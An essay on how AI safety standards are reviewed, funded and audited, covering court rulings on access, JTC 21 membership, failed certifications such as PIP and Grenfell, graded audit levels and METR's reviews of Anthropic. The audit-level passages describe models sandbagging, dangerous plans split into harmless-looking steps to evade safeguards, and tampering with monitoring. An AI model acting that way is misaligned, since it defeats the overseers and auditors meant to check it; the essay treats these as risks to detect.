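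**Recruiting reviewers and publishing their interests.** For the bank's standard, the drafters might want a fraud investigator, an insurance claims handler, a statistician, someone who builds agents and someone from a consumer group. It is usually better to admit people with a financial interest, publish their employers, clients and funding, and stop them from ruling on comments that affect their own firms. Excluding them would look more impartial, but it would remove many of the people who know how agents fail. The NSA had earlier strengthened another encryption standard against a kind of attack that academics had not yet discovered. NIST would have lost that help by excluding the agency, but it needed its own experts who could reject bad advice.

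**The organisers should pay some reviewers to attack the draft.** A prize costs nothing if nobody wins it, but an unclaimed prize is weak evidence that the draft is sound, because nobody knows how hard anyone tried. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a small version of the encryption scheme SIKE, and a 2022 attack did it in less than five minutes (Sutherland 2022, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*). A fee pays for a known amount of work, and reviewers can report what they tried even if they found nothing. Four reviewers working ten days each at £800 a day would cost £32,000.

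If the drafters divide the four into two teams and keep them apart, they can also estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The teams found 16 different flaws between them, so about four remain. If only two flaws had appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 60, with 40 still to find, and the draft would need another round. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the obvious ones, so the true number is probably higher.

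**The review should include a pilot on real systems.** The drafters can apply the standard themselves, which quickly shows them what is missing, or give it to outsiders, which shows whether people can use it without the drafters' help. Kim and colleagues took the first approach with their method for third-party assessment. The method includes a chart of who is responsible at each stage of a system's development, interview questions for each role, a report template, and a table for grading the development process and the results separately, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The overall verdict can also be that the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

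Kim and colleagues first interviewed four employees about a large company's tool for tagging documents. These interviews exposed gaps in the questions for certain roles and stages, which they filled before interviewing seven people about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The interviews revealed problems that no test of the model would have found. The company had built its tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI, had not properly consulted the intended users, and never deployed it. At the agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people but had no way to find out.

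The pilots also revealed weaknesses in the method. Some people without a technical background struggled with the questions, and one doubted that people who needed housing would understand them at all. Three of the six outside experts expected errors from causes such as differences in assessors' skills and judgement. One of the three also could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party assessment.

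This evidence is promising but early. The researchers ran both pilots themselves and found the experts through their own contacts and referrals. They did not collect the systems' data or performance records, although half of the rating table is about results. They disclosed funding from a university centre sponsored by the accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services. The University of York's AMLAS had a tougher trial because a different team applied it to the SMIRK emergency brake.

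**Drafters should answer every comment in public.** They can reply to each person separately, or group similar comments and answer each point once. Separate replies are more courteous, but grouped replies are easier to read and keep the work manageable. Either way, the drafters should say what they changed or why they changed nothing. A reply can still be inadequate. NIST told Schneier there was no evidence of a back door, but that was no reason to keep a design that allowed one. Someone outside the drafting group, such as an independent editor, should therefore be able to send back a reply that misses the point.

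The drafters could publish the reasons for every dissent and let each dissenter decide whether to be named. A vote count is simple and protects people whose employers might punish them for disagreeing, but an insurer can't learn from it what the objection was. A signed minority statement explains the objection, but fewer people will dare to write one. If X9 had published the objection to Dual_EC_DRBG in 2005, outside cryptographers could have examined it two years earlier. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* notes that others had seen the same weakness without drawing public attention to it.

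**Every edition needs a number, a date and a list of changes with reasons**, so that a certificate can refer to a specific text. Frequent editions close loopholes sooner but are harder for assessors to learn and for insurers to compare. The drafters could issue urgent corrections at any time and save other changes for a yearly edition.

**A standard should set a date for its next review.** In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that AI standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. Their example is ChatGPT, which changed its underlying models and then its modes of interaction in less than a year. They want a permanent board to keep audit standards up to date. This costs more than a committee that disbands after publication, but the board will still be there to receive later warnings. A fixed date ensures that the board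 reviews the standard even if nobody complains. If someone demonstrates that the standard can be broken, a review should start at once.

### Objections to open review

Openness helps attackers and people who want to game the test if the drafters publish everything at once. Castryck and Decru could post their attack immediately because SIKE was still a candidate, but the bank's agent is already paying refunds, so a reviewer who finds wording that makes it pay out every time should tell the bank first. The review's rules could allow 90 days for a repair before publication, and less if criminals are already using that wording. The deadline is essential because the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG stayed in the standard for years after committee members had discussed it.

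The drafters can keep the test scripts secret to prevent gaming, but publish the rules for writing them, the marking guide and some examples. They can also let a few reviewers inspect the secret scripts under a confidentiality agreement, and publish a digital fingerprint of the scripts, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single one. When the drafters retire the scripts, they release them so that outsiders can check that they match the fingerprint and assess the quality of the test.

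An organisation still has to keep the test scripts secret, and it should publish a list of everyone who has seen them. Manheim and colleagues mention that OpenAI had undisclosed access to FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, including many of the answers. The organisation can also draw each test at random in public, so that it can't choose easy tests for a favoured client. Felten suggested a similar method for the generator's two points, which NIST could easily have chosen in a public ceremony.

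A short review can catch many of the flaws that a long one would find. Cryptographers had broken about 33 of the 69 candidates in the post-quantum competition by late 2023, including 20 in roughly the first year. The competition took more than five and a half years to choose its first winners, by which time most AI systems would be obsolete. The drafters of an AI safety standard could publish a first edition after six months, label it as provisional, and keep paying people to attack it. A regulator might reasonably wait for a later edition before making the standard compulsory.

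*There are too few reviewers.* This is the hardest objection to answer, because the people who could find a subtle flaw in an AI test are also in demand at AI companies. Rainbow's critics returned when it had a chance of becoming a standard, which suggests that attention depends on the stakes. A regulator could create similar stakes by announcing which draft it is considering. The drafters can also save reviewers' time by sending the statistician only the pass marks and the fraud investigator only the clauses on payments. The published record should list any clauses that nobody qualified has examined.

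A company that wants to delay a standard could swamp the review by having an AI system write 10,000 plausible comments overnight, and a promise to answer every comment would make the tactic more effective. The drafters can reduce the problem by requiring each comment to name a clause and describe a specific fault, and by answering each distinct point only once. They should never treat the number of comments as a vote. They also shouldn't reject comments merely because AI wrote them, since those comments may identify real loopholes.

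The drafters can also use AI to sort the comments, provided that people check the sorting. Suppose the software marks 9,700 of the 10,000 comments as duplicates. If someone reads a random 300 of these and finds no new point, the drafters can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the 9,700 contain one. That could still be up to 97 comments, so the drafters should publish all 9,700 and let any sender whose point they missed ask for a reply.

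## Who can read, influence and pay for a standard

Most standards bodies charge for their standards, which limits who can read them and look for loopholes. Most of the experts who write standards are volunteers whose employers pay for their time, but standards bodies still need money for secretaries, editors and meetings, and they raise much of it by selling the standards. The European Commission explained to the Ombudsman that, in Europe, experts assign the rights in their contributions to CEN and CENELEC, and the national standards bodies sell the finished text.

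The price of one standard would matter little to the bank, but more to a small firm that builds loan software. At €150 each, the ten standards that the Commission requested for the AI Act would cost the firm €1,500, and standards usually refer to other standards that the firm would also have to buy. A researcher who wanted to compare how twenty standards define a failure would spend about €3,000 and would need permission to publish the texts side by side. A rejected loan applicant is unlikely to pay €150 to find out what test the bank's agent had to pass.

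### Two court rulings on free access

Public.Resource.Org, a small Californian non-profit that puts laws and official documents online, has won cases about this on both sides of the Atlantic.

In 2018 Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling. As in *James Elliott*, the Court treated a cited standard as part of EU law because of its legal effects. People must be able to read the law, partly so that they can check whether companies obey it. IPPT's *CJEU, 5 March 2024* (2024) reports the Court's conclusion that the rule of law, transparency, openness and good governance created an "overriding public interest" in disclosure.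 Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money?* calls the decision a landmark.

The Commission accepts that it must now disclose any standard that forms part of EU law. It cited EN 18286 under the AI Act in October 2026, so a researcher should be able to request a copy from the Commission instead of buying one. The Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 under the Act, so readers still have to pay for that standard.

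The American case, *ASTM v Public.Resource.Org*, began when three standards bodies, including the publisher of the National Electrical Code, sued Public.Resource.Org for posting their standards without permission. Governments had incorporated these standards into law by reference. In September 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington held that posting them for non-commercial purposes was fair use, an exception to copyright. The court reasoned that Public.Resource.Org made no profit and wanted to tell people what the law was, which differed from the publishers' purpose of producing good technical standards. It also found that the standards had weak copyright protection at best because they had the force of law, and that copying them whole was reasonable because the whole text was law.

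The publishers also argued that free copies would take away the sales that pay for their work. The judges were not convinced, because Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for fifteen years and the publishers had no economic analysis showing harm. ASTM's sales had even grown. Free copies probably do little damage to sales because a law usually names an old edition, while engineers want the current one.

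The rulings give people different rights. In the EU, anyone can ask the Commission for a cited standard, but this doesn't give them the right to republish it. On the day of the judgment, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC stressed in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) that they still held the copyright. In the United States, a non-profit may post the text for everyone, but the ruling doesn't require any agency to provide copies. The court didn't decide whether a standard keeps its copyright once it becomes law.

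The threat to sales is probably greater in Europe, because companies usually need the edition that the Commission cites. The American evidence is therefore only mildly reassuring for European standards bodies. It would be more reassuring for the publisher of an AI standard that changes every year, since most buyers would want a newer edition than the one in the law.

### Who sits on JTC 21

Readers with free access to a finished standard still can't see who wrote it. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent, unless it appears in the official minutes, which are not public. For its report *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory asked JTC 21's secretariat for a list of members and got no answer. It then searched online, mainly on LinkedIn, and found 143 people who said they were involved.

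| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies made up 55% of the committee's members. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, but most of these companies had only one representative. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee.

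A multinational can get several experts onto the committee by joining the national standards body in each country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it turned out that "they all have the same line manager". Consultants do not have to declare publicly who is paying them. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, says companies also bring their internal policies to the working groups as a starting text. A company has less to change if the standard stays close to its own policy.

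Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. These demands resemble the rules for the expert groups that advise the Commission on new laws. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the committee would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights.

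### The Commission's answers

The European Commission's account of the membership changed during the dispute. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), sent that January, officials acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. They also said they could see the full list of members, which had more than 200 names.

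In August 2025 the Commission told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Both statements can be true, because the list names only the national standards body that appointed each expert. But the earlier remark about a majority must then have been based on something else.

In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent out in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

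The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. The questionnaire may have classed consultants as independents, and doing the same with the 24 consultants in the campaigners' count would cut industry's share from 55% to 38%. People who answer a questionnaire about diversity may also differ from those who don't. If 110 of 200 experts worked for industry, and 30% of them responded along with 60% of the other 90, 62% of respondents would come from outside industry. The campaigners' count also missed everyone who keeps their committee work off the internet. If the committee had exactly 200 members, including all 143 whom the campaigners found, the combined share of corporations and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%.

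Publishing the affiliations would quickly settle this question. The questionnaire results are currently on a CEN-CENELEC platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check the response rate or the categories.

The number of experts is also a crude measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. But one well-briefed expert who attends every meeting can easily achieve more than three who also have to follow other committees.

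One of the Commission's two main reasons for refusing the campaigners' demands was that members of its own expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applied to JTC 21, this rule would exclude people who work for AI providers, who have much of the technical knowledge. This is a good argument against excluding them, but not against naming their employers. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess how it would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model.

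The Commission's other reason for refusing was that a draft is not yet law. A standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so in the Commission's view the 2024 judgment gives nobody a right to see drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It concluded that it had to refuse access because releasing these documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. Anyone who wants to influence the text can comment during the public enquiry. The weakness of this position is that the public gets a right to free access only when it is too late to change the text. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on minutes and lists of participants.

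### The Ombudsman's decision

Anjinho closed case 1974/2025/MIK on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable. She also found that the Commission reviews the substance of a standard before approving it and is working to involve more of civil society. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The European Ombudsman announced the outcome two days later under a headline about the request for transparency, not the finding in the Commission's favour.

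The request and the finding are compatible because the Ombudsman examines whether an EU institution has acted properly, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside her remit. The decision therefore doesn't establish that JTC 21 is balanced. Her suggestions are not binding. The Commission has some leverage over the standards bodies because it helps to fund them and writes the standardisation requests. Their six-monthly reports on AI must already cover how they include small firms and civil society, and a future standardisation request could also ask for a public list of experts and their employers and clients.

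Some critics would take the most contested subjects away from the standards bodies. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes Yeung and Shaw's argument that the Commission should preside over standards for politically disputed digital products, in the form of common specifications. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board check that each new product law doesn't delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. Either change would give more decisions to people who answer to the public. But the Commission would still need technical experts, many of whom work for the same companies, so it would have to publish their interests too.

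### Publishing without a second vote

Standards bodies may shorten these procedures when standards are late. Normally, national bodies vote and outsiders comment during a public enquiry, the drafters revise the text, and the national bodies then take a second, formal vote. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC allowed JTC 21 to skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the drafters would then deal with the enquiry comments in the next version. The boards also asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

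The main argument for this was timing. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, and the boards wanted the standards ready by the end of that year. A company that has to obey a law with no standard may well be worse off than one with an imperfect standard. CEN-CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said it had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. The working groups would still see each draft from the small group before the enquiry, which would remain open to everyone. The formal vote also adds little when the experts already agree, as when their working group unanimously approved the quality-management draft.

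The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that some JTC 21 experts had concerns, and that the chair drew up an implementation plan to take them into account. The most serious objection is to postponing comments. Suppose the draft tests the loan agent by changing applicants' first names, and someone points out in the enquiry that the agent could also discriminate by postcode. The drafters would normally have to deal with this before the final vote, but under the emergency procedure they could publish the test with the known gap, and the bank could rely on it as soon as the Commission cited it. The small drafting group is a separate concern, because the experts who are already most active tend to be those whose employers can spare them.

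The Commission can still refuse to cite a weak text, which provides some protection. National bodies can also vote against the draft in the enquiry if they consider a comment vital, but they risk delaying the whole standard over one clause.

Legislators have postponed the duties, so time pressure is now a weaker excuse for skipping the second vote. The first standard, EN 18286, did have a formal approval stage, so it may have had that vote. If the committee does skip the vote on later standards, it should publish the unresolved comments with each one. An insurer who knew about the postcode gap could ask the bank for an extra test, with almost no delay.

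The boards had already stopped registering new JTC 21 projects unrelated to the AI Act in September 2025, until the enquiries on the requested standards were over. This was a less controversial way to save time, because it freed scarce experts without removing a check on their work.

### Who pays, and what they may want in return

The EU pays four organisations to represent interests that would otherwise struggle to attend. The European Commission gives their average yearly grants, which cover standards of every kind:

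| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The total is about €4.2 million. If a specialist costs €120,000 a year, ETUC's grant would pay for three to cover every industry in which standards affect workers. IBM had four people on the AI committee alone. EU funding for the four organisations grew between 2015 and 2023, but they still report that the process is long, taking part is expensive and people with the right skills are hard to find. ECOS seems to follow the AI work without joining the technical discussions.

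Grants like these help people take part, but someone also has to pay for the standard itself. Each source of money gives the standard's owner a reason to write it slightly differently.

| Source of money | Bias it invites | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Frequent editions, and subjects with many buyers | Let everyone read the text online and charge for extra services |
| Membership fees | Clauses that suit the largest payers | Cap each member's share, and keep votes separate from fees |
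| Public grants | The government's priorities and deadlines | Fix the grant for several years |
| Levies on certificates | Easy requirements, so that more applicants pass | Charge every applicant, pass or fail |
| Philanthropy | The donor's favourite risks | Use several donors and publish the agreements |

Management-system standards may also be so common partly because they sell well. Almost any company can use one, whereas only a few laboratories would buy a method for testing refund agents, even if it prevented more losses.

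Suppose the bankers' standard for customer-service agents costs £400,000 a year to maintain, including paid reviewers and pilots. At £150 a copy, its owner would have to sell about 2,700 copies a year to cover this. If 1,000 agents are assessed each year, a levy of £400 on each would raise the same amount and leave the text free to read. The levy would add little to the price of an audit. If only successful applicants paid it, an owner who failed 200 of the 1,000 would lose £80,000, and so would have an incentive to pass them. Charging every applicant removes that incentive, though the owner would still gain if a reputation for leniency attracted more applicants.

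A levy raises nothing before the first assessments, so a new standard needs grants or donations first. A government grant is probably the better choice if the standard supports a law, because taxpayers already pay for the rest of the law. Philanthropic donors can move faster and fund subjects that no government has requested, but those who worry mainly about catastrophes may not care much about refunds. Donors can also stop paying when their interests change. Insurers could contribute too, as fire insurers did for Underwriters Laboratories until 1916. They have good reason to support requirements that reduce the losses they cover, but much less reason to pay for requirements that protect a loan applicant whose rejection never leads to a claim.

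## Choosing and supervising the assessors

A levy can pay for a standard, but someone also has to pay the firm that checks compliance with it. Usually the company under assessment pays, and it chooses the firm too. The bank could ask three certifiers to quote for its refund agent and hire whichever promised the least trouble. A scheme's owner therefore has six decisions to make, in this order:

1. who may assess
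2. who chooses and pays them
3. what they may see
4. how deep they go
5. what they publish
6. who can remove them

The early decisions limit the later ones. An assessor who depends on one client will hesitate to demand more access, and one who has seen little will not have much to publish.

### The PIP breast implants

From 1997 the German company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, and certified PIP's quality system. PIP had approval to use a medical silicone gel but filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone.

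TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined the company's business records or ordered tests on the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that staff removed the evidence beforehand. The fraud came out in March 2010, when French government inspectors went to the factory. By then hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

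One early sign was that surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. Another was a warning letter the FDA sent PIP in 2000 about poor manufacturing practices, although it concerned saline implants. The most useful sign was probably in the accounts. If a factory sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, it needs 30 tonnes of gel. If it has invoices for only 10 tonnes of the approved kind, an auditor can tell that something is wrong.

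Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But it had to take all the steps necessary to do its job if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. The Court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages.

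Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim, because the lower courts had found nothing that should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious. In 2020 the same court held that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients, and sent a health insurer's claim back to a lower court. French courts contradicted one another for years before appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris both held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2021. People who rely on a certificate therefore cannot be sure that the certifier will have to pay if the certificate is wrong.

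The EU responded by adding the missing checks to its rules. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make an unannounced visit at least once every three years, test samples, and compare the raw materials a company buys with the products it makes. The medical device regulation of 2017 made unannounced visits compulsory, though only once every five years. It also generally stops a lead auditor from auditing the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

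An AI assessor can look for a similar second record that the company would find hard to fake. At the bank, the assessor could compare the refunds in the agent's log with those in the payment system. The assessor could also call the public customer-service line without notice to check that the certified version is the one that answers.

### Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. It spread mainly because the cladding panels had a core of flammable plastic. The public inquiry's final report of September 2024 found that manufacturers had deliberately misled the market, and that the testers and certifiers had allowed them to.

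Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, wanted to sell it for tall buildings. In 2014 it had a wall containing the insulation tested at the Building Research Establishment, with fire-resistant boards added in critical places so that the wall would pass. The inquiry found that the laboratory was complicit and that its report did not mention the boards.

The cladding had a certificate from the British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products. The manufacturer, Arconic, had withheld test results showing that the panels burned far worse when folded into the shape the builders later used on the tower. The inquiry concluded that the Board had not managed the conflict between keeping its customers and being rigorous. UKAS, which accredited the Board, noticed some of its weaknesses but did not always make the Board correct them, and relied too much on the candour of the organisations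 it assessed.

The inquiry also criticised the National House Building Council, which inspected building work and sold warranties on new homes. The council stood to lose money if the work was bad, yet the inquiry found that it was unwilling to upset the builders who were its customers. An insurer's financial stake in good work therefore does not guarantee that it will inspect strictly.

Early signs had appeared here too. In a government-funded test in 2001, a wall with the same type of panel burned violently within minutes, but the government did not publish the result. Similar panels fed fires on towers in the Gulf from 2012.

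The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator, which would also certify products. Each certificate would include all the test results that supported it, and manufacturers would have to hand over a product's full test history. In February 2025 the government accepted the idea of a single regulator, but refused to let it issue certificates because it would then be supervising its own work. The rule on test history is easy to copy for AI, and would prevent the bank from submitting the one test its agent passed while omitting nine it failed.

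### Who may assess

ISO/IEC 42006 sets out what assessors of AI management systems need to know. The audit team must understand how organisations build and use AI systems and what can go wrong. The people who review the team's report and decide on the certificate need enough of the same knowledge to challenge it. An accreditation body can also check the certifier's quote against the rules on audit time. If the calculation gives nine days for the bank and the certifier quoted four, the certifier has to explain the difference.

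But a certifier could follow ISO/IEC 42006 perfectly and still end up in TÜV Rheinland's position, having seen a sound quality manual but no test of the product.

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, examines what would make AI assurance a profession. It draws on interviews with 15 people who assess AI systems, write standards or train assessors. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assessor needs technical knowledge, familiarity with the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each is needed and who should certify assessors. Some also found that standards narrowed their work, because clients wanted them to check only what the standard mentioned.

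Groves and colleagues conclude that certifying individual professionals will not solve everything, and recommend separate tracks for different specialisms. This makes sense for the bank, because someone who can test whether a loan agent discriminates may not know how a gang would trick a refund agent. Fifteen interviews can't show how common each opinion is, but they suggest that an assessor's certificate is currently a poor guide to which systems that person can judge.

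The paper also defines "third party" more strictly than ISO/IEC do. For Groves and colleagues, a third-party assessor has no contract with the company it assesses, so a certifier that the bank hires would be a second party, though ISO/IEC would still count it as a third party. A contract for "a third-party audit" should specify which definition applies.

### Who chooses and pays

Suppose five certifiers each have a 30% chance of wrongly passing a weak agent, and their mistakes are independent. If the bank can try them one after another in private, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the scheme picks one certifier by lot and counts only the first result, the chance stays at 30%. The problem is worse if the certifiers differ in strictness, because the bank's consultants will soon know which is easiest.

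Brundage and colleagues deal with this at length in their January 2026 proposal for auditing developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They would forbid payments that depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, since an auditor may still fear losing the next contract. They want research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the audited company, and progress towards using them by the end of 2026. Other safeguards include:

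- no shares in the audited company for lead auditors, and disclosure of shares held by anyone else on the team
- a waiting period for people who move between an auditor and a company it audits
- limits on selling consulting services to audit clients
- a public register of conflicts of interest
- standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop for an auditor who accepts less access

Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is hard to apply in frontier AI because there are so few developers. An audit firm that worked only for these developers would need at least seven of them as clients to keep each below 15% of its fees. It could also take on clients such as banks and hospitals, or the limit could be higher. Experts are scarce too, and many hold shares in AI companies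 or have recently worked for one. The proposal would let people with these ties advise on a narrow technical question under a lead auditor who has none. Nuclear plant operators reached a similar compromise at INPO, where industry peers could help inspect a plant only if they worked for a different company.

For an ordinary scheme such as the bank's, a simple solution is to charge every applicant a fixed fee, pool the money, and let the scheme owner assign certifiers by lot from those with the right skills. The bank could no longer choose a certifier it likes, and certifiers would have less reason to improve their service. The scheme owner could let the bank object once, with a written reason.

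### What they may see and how deep they go

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction. Auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its policies, the law and good industry practice.

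They look so widely because an auditor who assesses one part of a company correctly can still misjudge the company as a whole. A developer's public chatbot may have excellent safeguards while its staff use an internal version with far fewer. A model that refuses dangerous requests in conversation may still carry out a dangerous plan when other software breaks the plan into harmless-looking steps. A well-protected public service is of little use if thieves can copy the model from a poorly guarded server and run it without the safeguards.

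The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit supports. The costs are very rough estimates, and the last column shows the proposal's expectations from January 2026.

| Level | Length | Main access | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, and some documents about it | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
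| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, training data, records and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including the hardware, with inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

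At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, such as writing working attack software, and can switch the safety filters on and off. They take most of what the company tells them on trust. They could report, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But they could easily miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, or a second system that nobody mentioned.

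AAL-2 auditors repeat some of the company's tests and look for signs that a model underperforms on purpose. They read the company's safety cases and past incident reports, and ask staff how decisions are really made. This can expose carelessness and selectively chosen results. They also compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. Nobody made a similar check on gel invoices at PIP. But the auditors examine only samples, and assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

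An auditor at AAL-3 may examine any system or decision and follows major decisions as they happen. Records of computing use should reveal any large training run the company has not disclosed. Someone other than the company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body receives the full report. A very sophisticated deception could still escape detection, for example one that tampers with the monitoring equipment.

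At AAL-4, assessors assume that a well-funded company is trying to cheat. Several independent teams inspect without warning, engineers take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing. This approach is modelled on arms control and could be used to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Both levels would improve on self-assessment, but neither is designed to catch determined fraud, so an insurer that covers large losses should not assume that "moderate assurance" rules it out. The contributors include people who work for likely auditors, among them AIUC, UL Solutions and several evaluation groups, and who have therefore helped define services their employers may sell.

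Companies have legitimate reasons to protect some information. Auditors can work on company premises or on monitored laptops, and each can see only some of the secrets. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

### What they publish: METR's reviews of Anthropic

Three reviews from 2026 show how hard it is to turn private access into public evidence. In the first, from May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined a section of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that a staff survey behind this argument was too small and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based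 on the report alone, and agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. The review covers the danger that models pursue aims their developer did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

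A certificate with only a "low risk" rating would have left out most of this. An insurer would want to know that the risk was low because the models could not yet do enough damage, since that reason gets weaker with each new model. A standard should therefore require assessors to give two separate verdicts, one on the risk and one on whether the company's evidence supports its claim.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They ran no tests of their own, so the review had less access than even AAL-1 calls for. Some examples they read made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but outsiders can't check that judgement because those examples are missing from the public version. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it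 redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

The terms improved that month. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR staff now have access similar to that of employees. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there are six of these evaluators and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to leave out certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

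The next assessment showed how much that exception matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year's work for one person, and the closest of the three assessments to AAL-2. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

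METR had secured the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures are a good minimum for any standard. Readers still can't check the conclusion, but they can see how much they are taking on trust. A standard could go further by having the full version sent to a regulator, or by letting a second assessor read the redacted evidence and publish whether it agrees.

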